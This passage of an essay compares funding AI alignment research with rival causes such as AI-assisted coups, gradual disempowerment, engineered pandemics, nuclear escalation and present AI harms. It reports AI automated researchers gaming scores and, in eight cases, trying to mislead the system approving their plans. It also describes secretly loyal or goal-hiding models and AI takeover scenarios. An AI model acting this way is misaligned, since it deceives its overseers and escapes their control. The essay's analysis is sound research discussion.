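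AI safety seems to have moved some way in this direction. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which advertises jobs at Coefficient, claims that a new grantmaker there would probably direct over $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, it claims, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

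A commenter found this hard to believe, because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The post's author answered that some groups want money from other donors so that they depend less on Coefficient, some could do good with more money but not enough good to meet Coefficient's standard, and some are waiting for someone to assess them. The author thus partly conceded the point, since a donor who can assess such groups herself may still find excellent uses for money.

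The shortage of people should also ease, since money can pay for training, higher salaries and more computing power. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers people up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity. But it takes years to become an experienced researcher, and an organisation can only take on so many beginners at once.

Much more money may be coming. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates that $6.84 billion a year of new money could go to AI safety in the strict sense, nearly all of it from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. If returns are logarithmic, adding that amount to the 2026 total would cut the value of the next dollar by almost four fifths. The Counterfactual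 argues that expanding existing organisations won't be enough to use such sums well.

That is a reason for the funder to give now, before the field becomes crowded. But the new money depends on the value of AI companies. Austin Chen asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely those companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and one commenter cites an AI model's estimate of 10%. Another commenter suggests that safety funding would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A funder whose wealth isn't in AI shares might still be especially useful then, because other donors would have less to give.

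### How much would be enough

A field can triple in size and still be far too small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount comes to about 5% of GDP a year. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

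In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. Spending more on safety reduces consumption now but raises the chance of surviving to consume later. The society should keep increasing safety spending until the gain in expected survival from the last dollar is worth only as much as the consumption given up.

Whether more alignment work is worth funding depends on how much risk it removes. Spending 1% of GDP on it for ten years would cost about $9,000 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, and ignoring discounting, this is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.09 percentage points. The spending would therefore have to remove 9% of the risk if the total risk is 1%, or 90% if the total is 0.1%.

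Jones finds that in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. *Preventing the Terminator scenario* gives some of his results. In a case where spending can remove half the risk, the best budget is about four times what the United States spends on defence. If the risk is half as large to begin with, the best budget falls to 8.3% of GDP. If spending can remove only 20% of the original risk, it is 5.9%. Giving weight to children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%.

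One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about 160 times the philanthropic total for 2026. Only enormous company and government spending would close that gap, so the third premise looks strong if safety spending works about as well as Jones assumes. But he doesn't measure how well it works, and he tells Gilson (2026) that he can't give an exact figure for what society should spend. His model also covers the risk from people who use AI to make weapons, so some of the money might do more good outside alignment. Like Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the model doesn't show how much the next $10 million would achieve.

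### The commercial incentive

One reason to expect little from that $10 million is that AI companies may solve the problem without it. They have good reason to try, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or deletes the wrong files. They also have far more money than any charity and direct access to the newest models. A donor who funds research the companies would have done anyway only saves them money.

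Companies will probably fix faults that customers notice, because those faults hurt sales. This incentive is much less likely to work for a system that behaves well until it has a chance to take control, because such a system could sell very well in the meantime. The company would also bear only a tiny part of the loss. A company worth $1 trillion that runs a 0.1% risk of killing everybody has an expected loss of $1 billion, so if it considered only its shareholders' money, it would refuse to pay $2 billion to remove that risk. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use, the expected loss to Americans alone is $2.3 trillion.

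Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cites this year's break-ins by AI agents as failures of leading companies to police themselves or design safe experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for regulation and independent testing, which suggests that they don't think the market is enough to ensure safety, though some analysts suspect them of trying to set the terms of their own supervision. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and thinks that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. His concerns are mostly about harms more ordinary than extinction, and companies should have a stronger commercial reason to prevent those harms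 than to prevent extinction.

The funder should therefore avoid paying for work that makes next year's product more reliable. Her money is more likely to make a difference if she spends it on problems that don't cost companies sales, or on outsiders who check the companies' work.

### Karnofsky's case for modest progress

Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even without a breakthrough. The first AI systems able to do most research might be only about as capable as people. If so, fairly simple measures might keep them under control, such as accurate feedback in training, tests in unusual situations and using some systems to check others. Developers could then set large numbers of these systems to work on making their successors safe.

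Karnofsky thought the outcome could go many ways and that every improvement would help, so he didn't mean that people could relax. His view places humanity somewhere near the steep part of the logistic curve. But his argument favours funding alignment only if the modest progress he counts on is still in doubt.

The most serious objection concerns handing alignment research over to AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, considers what could go wrong even if those systems aren't trying to sabotage the work. Much of alignment research has no clear test of success, so people may be unable to tell a sound result from a persuasive but mistaken one. If they and their AI systems overlook the same errors, developers could go ahead with a dangerous model because they wrongly believe it is safe. Failing to find a solution would be less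 dangerous in one respect, because the developers would know they had failed.

Neither side can yet show which is more likely. Karnofsky's plan depends on people recognising when AI has done good work, so research on how to check that work would be valuable even to someone who shares his optimism.

### Turning from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its history on technical alignment research, but in January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication. Its leaders thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment before AI became powerful enough to kill everyone. They wanted governments to agree to halt development of the most advanced systems, which would give researchers more time.

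The logistic curve shows why their pessimism leads to this choice. We can compare a research project that improves the odds of avoiding takeover by a tenth with a campaign that raises the chance of an international halt by one percentage point, assuming a halt would cut the risk of takeover to 20%.

| Risk without a halt | Fall in risk from research | Fall in risk from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
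| 99% | 0.10 points | 0.79 points |
| 50% | 2.38 points | 0.30 points |

The campaign does about eight times as much good as the research if the risk is 99%, but only about an eighth as much if the risk is 50%. The two do equal good at a risk of about 92%. So two people who agree on what each project would achieve can make opposite choices if they disagree about the risk.

The figures are invented, and raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point may be the hardest part for the campaign to achieve. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. An international halt would also need China's agreement and a way to check that nobody was cheating. If a campaign of the same cost raised the chance of a halt by only a tenth of a percentage point, research would be slightly better even at a risk of 99%.

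The institute's best answer is that political opinion can change quickly, while urgency won't make a research problem that needs decades any easier. But political work and alignment research also support each other. Evidence that models deceive their developers gives governments a reason to act, and a halt would achieve little if nobody used the time for research. Someone who accepts the institute's view of the danger might still fund research that would help persuade governments or enforce an agreement.

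### When alignment research adds risk

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen raises the more radical objection that the deepest danger from superintelligent AI is the power it gives, whoever controls it. A system that understands science far better than people might discover cheap ways to cause enormous destruction, and a perfectly obedient one would share them with a user who wanted them. Alignment research also makes AI more useful and acceptable to customers and governments, which attracts investment and speeds up development.

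The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT.

If alignment research cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 9% but raised the combined risk of misuse and power concentration from 8% to more than about 9%, it would do net harm. Nielsen's argument doesn't require alignment research to fail, because the harm could come from the research succeeding.

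Paul Christiano, one of the developers of the method, has replied that companies could have made a nearly as useful product by simpler means, so the research brought powerful AI forward only slightly. This reply is fairly good for a single technique but weaker for the field as a whole, since companies could hardly sell agents that nobody could control. Developers can also align a system with more than its user's wishes. For example, they can train it to refuse to help with weapons, though a thief who copies the model may be able to remove that training.

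The seriousness of the objection depends on the research. A company gains a lot from a better way of making models follow instructions, but may lose sales because of a test that reveals when a model is hiding something. So Nielsen's argument and the commercial one both support research that companies have little reason to pay for, Nielsen's because such research adds less to the race and the commercial one because nobody else will fund it.

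### What automated researchers can already do

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much alignment research AI systems can do by themselves. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, the job of training smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs;
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards;
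- following instructions hidden in a document;
- seeking power without need;
- stating things the model knows to be false;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- letting people's social group affect what it writes about them;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success;
- hiding uncertainty.

Five copies worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the result with the others. The copies were not allowed to imitate a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions. A method failed automatically if it clearly damaged the smaller model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

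A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If the original model got 60% and the new version got 80%, the method closed half the gap and scored 50%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero overall, while one that closed half the gap on all three would score 50%.

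The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the original model on tests they had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

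The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The automated score was the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The strongest specialists at AI companies might also have done better. However, starting the automated researchers from a human idea didn't improve their results, so the humans' judgment about which ideas to pursue gave no visible advantage on these problems.

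In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

Somebody had already built a test for each of these problems. The study doesn't show that AI can find unknown dangers or stop a capable system from hiding its aims, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later gave it a more modest title. They also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases by trying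 to mislead the system that approved their plans.

### Whether human work is worth more or less

An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it trains models on, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. This makes paying a human now much less attractive for work that both can do. If AI will produce the same result next year for a few hundred dollars, a funder who pays a human now only gets it a year sooner. That is worth a lot if someone needs the result within the year to prevent a catastrophe, and very little otherwise.

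Human work on alignment may keep its value if AI takes over only part of it. A researcher might spend 32 hours of each project on experiments and eight on choosing the question and checking the answer. If AI runs the experiments, she can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Under logarithmic returns, making everybody five times as productive doesn't change the value of adding one more such researcher, because she still adds the same percentage to the total. If AI systems can also choose the questions and check the answers, they add to the total without her, so her work becomes a smaller percentage of it and is worth less.

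Cheap AI labour will speed up the development of more powerful systems as well as alignment research, and it may speed up development more. Developers can usually tell quickly whether a model has become better at programming, but Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. If alignment research does fall behind, human work on it now would be more urgent, particularly on tests for dangers that nobody can yet measure, since every automated researcher could use those tests later.

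At $4 an hour, the funder's $10 million would buy 2.5 million hours of automated research, far more than she could afford to have people check thoroughly. If every 100 hours of research needed ten hours of human checking at $150 an hour, the total cost would be $1,900, nearly 80% of it for checking. A method that cut the checking to one hour would lower the total to $550, so the same budget would pay for almost three and a half times as much checked research.

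## How rival pathways compare

Alignment work could greatly reduce risk without being the best use of the funder's next dollar, so the fourth premise of the case for putting it first is that no other pathway does more good per unit of effort. Supporters of a rival pathway can dispute this by arguing that the catastrophe they want to prevent is more likely, or that extra money would do more to prevent it. People who put AI's present harms first often object instead to choosing priorities by the chance of extinction.

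### Coups with AI's help

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group, or even one person, could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They consider this risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected, so their case for working on it rests mainly on how much extra effort would reduce it.

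Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A head of state could escape this dependence by replacing them with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to him and have it build the same loyalty into later models, including those that armies eventually use. Researchers have already made models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though only as demonstrations. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup. They might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

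Success at alignment could make it easier to seize power, since a would-be dictator needs AI systems that follow his orders. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with a coup, but they may also make versions that carry out any request. One of Davidson's readers suggested never making such versions. A less strict rule would be to make them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

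Extra money could pay outside experts to check models for secret loyalties. It could also fund monitoring of how staff use AI, security against insiders who tamper with a model, and campaigns for laws that make companies disclose what their systems can do. Several of these measures would help against AI takeover too. If an audit lowered the risk of takeover by 0.004 percentage points and the risk of a coup by 0.01, the funder should count both reductions.

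A rough estimate of spending is enough to support the claim that coup prevention is neglected. If a lasting coup were a third as likely as AI takeover, equally bad and equally tractable, an extra dollar would do more good preventing coups than preventing AI takeover, as long as coup prevention received less than a third as much money. A third of this year's roughly $1.85 billion in AI safety philanthropy is about $617 million, and it would be very surprising if spending on preventing coups came close to that.

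Tractability is more doubtful. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while seizing power, although rules enforced by software or overseen by outsiders would be harder to remove. A leader who hears about the danger might also put his own allies in charge of AI or race to build it first. Another critic thinks most measures against concentrated power would probably do more harm than good by spreading dangerous technology to more people. That is a good objection to giving everyone the most capable models, but not to auditing models for secret loyalties, which doesn't spread the technology.

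One reader objected that preventing a coup could make things worse if the coup would have ended the race to build AI, and with it the risk of AI takeover. Suppose a future without any takeover is worth 100, one under a human dictator is worth 90, and one after an AI takeover is worth nothing. If the risk of AI takeover is 15%, the future without a coup is worth 85 on average, less than the 90 under the dictator.

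The result depends on the assumption that the dictator is fairly benign. If his rule were worth 50, preventing the coup would gain 35 points. Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be even worse than AI takeover. A coup also might not end the risk of AI takeover. Its leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and since most people would oppose him, he couldn't easily use people to check those systems. The systems might then keep the power for themselves. Still, the objection is a good reason for the funder to ask how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover.

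### Gradual disempowerment

The case for working on gradual disempowerment rests mainly on its probability. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is far above the median answers in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, even though those answers cover extinction and permanent disempowerment from AI by any route.

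The process would start with ordinary competition. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Wages would shrink, and consumers would lose influence as a result.

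A government could tax AI companies and share out the money. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes, so this economic fix would put more strain on politics. Giving the state power over AI-made culture would cause a similar problem, because officials could decide what citizens read and hear. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

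Money could pay for measuring the problem, such as by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. It could also fund campaigns for compulsory human oversight or taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule gives up, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. They also suggest faster democratic procedures, AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, and basic research on how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving people. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

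Extreme neglect could make up for much of this difficulty. Suppose the risk is 25% and the world spends $20 million a year on it. The funder's $10 million would raise spending by half, which is 0.585 of a doubling. To match pathway B's reduction of 0.0141 percentage points, each doubling would have to remove only about 0.1% of the risk, a fiftieth of the 5% assumed for B. But if nobody knows what to do, even 0.1% may be too optimistic. At this stage, the most promising grants are probably those for finding out whether anything would work.

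Some critics doubt that gradual disempowerment would run its course. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of it share the assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause in that progress, or a crisis that led governments to restrict AI, could leave people in charge. People would also have more time to notice a slow danger. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same process would weaken people's ability to correct it, since companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

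Others think people wouldn't need economic power if AI systems cared about everyone's interests. AI that served all of humanity might look after people who had nothing to offer in return, but somebody would have to persuade developers to build it. If developers instead aligned AI with its owner's wishes, everyone else could be left poor and powerless.

### AI misuse and engineered pandemics

Most published forecasts give an engineered pandemic a lower probability than AI takeover. Supporters of biological defence don't usually need to dispute this, because their better argument is that governments and donors already know some useful things to buy. Many supporters also worry that AI will make an engineered pandemic more likely by teaching beginners to make viruses.

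*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that worry in a laboratory with 153 people who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They were randomly divided into two groups. One could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

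The participants' five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

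Only four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Many of the models' suggestions for assembling DNA were wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, although chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

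Nine successes are too few to show much. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

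The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or carry out the steps as a single project, as a real attacker would have to. These omissions probably made success easier. But companies have since released more capable models, and trained biologists may gain more from AI than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give beginners a large benefit, but weak evidence about skilled attackers or later models.

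The case for biological defence would hold either way. If engineered pandemics had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and beginners working without AI accounted for a fifth of that, their share would be 0.8 percentage points. If AI made beginners 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and they made the same number of attempts, the total risk would rise to about 4.3%. With the multiplier at the top of its range, the total would rise to 5.3%, and most of it would still come from skilled people and laboratory accidents.

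Broad defences such as better masks and cleaner indoor air work the same way against a terrorist's virus, a laboratory leak or a natural disease, and people can use them without knowing how the outbreak began. A safeguard in an AI model stops only attackers who would have needed that model. If a quarter of the risk came from AI-assisted attacks, perfect safeguards on every model would remove a quarter of it. Masks and air cleaning that prevented a third of all catastrophes would reduce the risk more, even though they often failed.

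An epidemic grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose a new airborne disease would spread from each person to three others. Masks that halved transmission would cut this to 1.5, and air cleaning that cut the remaining transmission by 40% would bring it down to 0.9, so the epidemic would shrink. Either measure alone would slow the epidemic but not stop it. With only the masks, one case would lead to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with about 59,000 with neither measure.

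Buying such equipment for a whole population is a job for governments. If a reusable mask cost $20, the funder's $10 million would pay for 500,000 of them, while one for every American would cost about $6.6 billion. She would probably do more good by paying for tests of cheaper designs, or for a campaign to persuade a government to build a stockpile. The measures also do little against diseases that don't spread through the air, and masks help only if people wear them.

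Pandemic prevention may also be less neglected than AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that yearly spending on preventing worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion, which could be over five times this year's philanthropy for AI safety. If the figure is near $10 billion and the two problems are equally important, pandemic work would have to be more than five times as tractable to be the better use of the next dollar. The comparison is unfair to pandemic work because its total includes government money and the AI total doesn't. The totals also don't show how much any one measure receives, and a cheap, useful mask could be badly underfunded in a field with plenty of money.

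### Limiting a nuclear war

Most people who want to prevent a nuclear catastrophe try to stop anyone from using the first weapon. In Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, researcher Christian Ruhl argues for paying more attention to what happens after the first explosion, the part of the timeline the title refers to. He sees leverage in work that might keep a small war from becoming a very large one, because he thinks other donors have neglected it, but he doesn't think nuclear war is likelier than they do.

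For the sake of argument, he supposes that a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion. Preventing the war would be worth 10,000 times as much as preventing the attack. Nearly all the expected damage from nuclear weapons therefore comes from wars that continue after the first strike.

In late 2022 Ruhl searched a database of grants on nuclear issues and found that at most one-thirtieth of the money went to work on the period after a first strike. He included doubtful cases, so the true share was probably lower. The grants he lists total about $16.7 million, and roughly three quarters of that paid for research on the effects of a nuclear war or on producing food after a catastrophe. The only grant specifically for controlling escalation was $400,000.

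Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war starts this century, and a 20% chance that such a war, if it starts, grows large enough to end civilisation. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. Halving either figure would halve the risk, but preventing war gets at least 29 times as much money as limiting one. If the two kinds of work are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does at least 29 times as much good when spent on limiting a war.

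Government spending could shrink that advantage. The American military command in charge of nuclear weapons makes plans for how a war might unfold, but secrecy makes it impossible to say how much it spends on limiting a nuclear war. If private donors gave $29 million to prevention and $1 million to limitation, and governments spent another $20 million on each, the totals would be $49 million and $21 million, and the next dollar would do only about 2.3 times as much good on limitation as on prevention. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert whom Ruhl interviewed, sees official interest as a reason to work on the subject, because policy is easier to change when a government already cares about the issue.

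Ruhl suggests studying how the United States and China could contain a war in which North Korea had used a nuclear weapon, and how enemies could offer peace terms once a nuclear war had begun. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* also recommends work on controlling escalation and ending wars, on the grounds that donors who can't tell which measures work should favour neglected ones. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for research on how AI-enabled targeting, space technology and missile defence affect the risk of escalation. Its grants may have made the subject less neglected than Ruhl's 2022 figures suggest, though the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest nuclear funders, planned to stop making nuclear grants in 2023.

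The most serious doubt is whether a donor can influence a nuclear war at all. A reader of Ruhl's work pointed out that even if escalation isn't certain, donors may be unable to make it less likely, and leaders at war usually make decisions in small, closed groups. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest issue, but thought such a neglected subject should still have some easy opportunities. Neither view has much evidence behind it, because no war has been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides.

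Another reader argued that past grants underestimate future spending, because once a nuclear war began, governments would spend heavily on limiting it and would know who was fighting and why. This objection is stronger for food supplies, which governments could expand over months, than for a reliable way of contacting an enemy within the first hour, which has to be prepared before anyone knows that it will be useful.

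Work on surviving a nuclear war could also make leaders more willing to risk one. In the example, research that cut the chance that a war escalates from 20% to 18% would do net harm if it also raised the chance of war from 5% to more than about 5.6%. Ruhl thinks the worry is valid but notes that wars can start by accident, and that protecting civilians may discourage an attack by making its results harder to predict.

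### Present harms

Other critics of the focus on alignment want more attention given to the harm that AI already does. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously too, but they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because nothing that happens to people today could outweigh the result.

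The objection applies to only some arguments for reducing existential risk. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions passes a cost-benefit test even if only people alive today count. Müller and Spielkamp also argue that benefits elsewhere can't excuse a violation of someone's basic rights. That would rule out, say, spying on everybody to prevent a pandemic, but not paying for cleaner air or safety research, which violates nobody's rights.

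Müller and Spielkamp also argue that human rights violations could raise the risk of catastrophe. Violations could weaken democracy, weak democracies could fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with existential threats. They think longtermists give this route too little weight because its causes are complicated and hard to model. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose present abuses involving AI have a 20% chance of badly weakening democracy, which then has a 20% chance of preventing cooperation, which then has a 10% chance of allowing a catastrophe that cooperation would have stopped. The overall probability is 0.4%, similar to published estimates for nuclear war. Müller and Spielkamp accept that their claim needs empirical research.

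Extra money could fund work with visible results. AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how AI affects people's rights, and investigates discrimination by algorithms, the spread of data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. It found, for example, that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation often failed to cover regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland. A donor can check whether a company fixed such a fault, but not whether the risk of extinction fell slightly.

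Some people also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Talk of extinction would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and that would have to reduce action on present harms. Executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could certainly hinder that action. But it is unclear whether talk of extinction made them prominent, and companies also worry about immediate harms because those damage their brands.

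Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news headlines about AI affect public concern. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or its potential benefits. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

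*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms, including biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of concern and use it up on extinction.

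The experiments didn't test how governments and foundations divide their money, or what years of news coverage might do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about institutions, and reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. Even if people can worry about two dangers at once, money that a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research. To show that these grants crowded out other work, they would need to know what the money would have paid for otherwise. If a tenth of it would have gone to work on AI's present harms, that work lost about $34 million. If the rest would have gone to pandemics or malaria, the critics should object to effective altruists' priorities in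 general.

### What can wait for more capable AI

If AI systems will soon be far better than people at solving problems, perhaps people should align them first and leave everything else, including the rival pathways, to them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this plan in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think it makes sense for many problems but not all, because some will arise before AI can help and some solutions take a long time to prepare.

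The funder can account for later AI by estimating the chance that it would solve each problem without her grant. Suppose a $10 million grant would do ten units of good on either of two problems if AI never helped. If later AI has an 80% chance of making the grant unnecessary for the first problem and a 20% chance for the second, the grant's expected value is two units on the first and eight on the second.

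Many questions in science and philosophy can probably wait until more capable AI can help answer them. Preventing a coup is more urgent, because one might happen while AI is becoming powerful, and a dictator who controlled the best systems wouldn't use them to restore democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of resources in space. Countries may agree to share them while nobody knows who will get there first, but a country that has already pulled ahead has much less reason to sign. They also warn that developers may train AI to deny having feelings, whether or not it has them, so people who left the question of AI welfare to such a system could get a dishonest answer.

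A nuclear war or a pandemic could happen at any time, so protection such as stockpiled masks has to be in place beforehand, though some of the research could wait. It is less clear whether work on gradual disempowerment could wait. Disempowerment may unfold slowly enough for AI to help people understand it, but they might have lost the power to act by the time good advice arrived. Later AI also can't undo most of the harm that present systems do to people in the meantime. Müller and Spielkamp make a similar complaint about environmental damage, asking what would happen if AI didn't deliver a solution such as fusion power quickly enough.

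In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says he was sceptical of or frustrated by much of the early discussion of misaligned AI in 2012 and 2013. He now thinks that the foundational work of that period had a large effect, and hopes that early work on the other problems could do the same. This suggests that a field can be worth starting before anyone knows exactly what to do, though one success doesn't show how often early work succeeds, since people tend to forget the early efforts that failed.

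These comparisons leave the fourth premise unproven. Work on coups challenges it most directly, because its supporters say it is about as important as alignment and much more neglected. Biological defence has better evidence that its measures work. Neither clearly beats alignment, since nobody has measured how much risk an extra dollar would remove in any of the three areas. The table's probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war are the published estimates for extinction or existential catastrophe.

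| Rival | Probability | Tractability | Neglectedness | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Unknown, though supporters think it as important as AI takeover | Moderate, because audits and security could help but a leader might remove them | Probably high | Past coups and laboratory demonstrations, but no coup that used advanced AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disputed, with one estimate of 50% | Low, because nobody has a plausible plan | Probably very high | Mostly theory and historical comparison |
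| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% to 3.3% | Fairly high for airborne diseases, mainly through governments | Moderate, with yearly spending probably under $10 billion | Experience of real pandemics and one small trial of AI's help to beginners |
| Nuclear war | About 0.07% to 0.55% | Unknown for limiting a war | High for limiting a war, with at most one-thirtieth of nuclear grants in 2022 | Grant records for neglect, but only theory for whether limitation would work |
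| Present harms | Already happening, though rarely existential | High for particular faults | Disputed | Documented cases, and experiments on public concern but not on funding |

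## Deciding when the estimates cannot be trusted

Leverage is usually harder to estimate than probability, because it depends on what would have happened without the money. If the funder pays for stricter laboratory safety and no virus escapes in the next 20 years, she still won't know whether one would have escaped otherwise.

The effects are also tiny compared with the uncertainty about the risks. Her $10 million would lower the risk from pathway B from 4% to about 3.986%. Sensible forecasters might put that risk anywhere between 1% and 10%, so she could not detect the grant's effect by comparing their forecasts before and after it. She has to reason about what the money would buy, whether it would work and what other donors would do, and she can go wrong at each step.

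### Visible results and familiar fields

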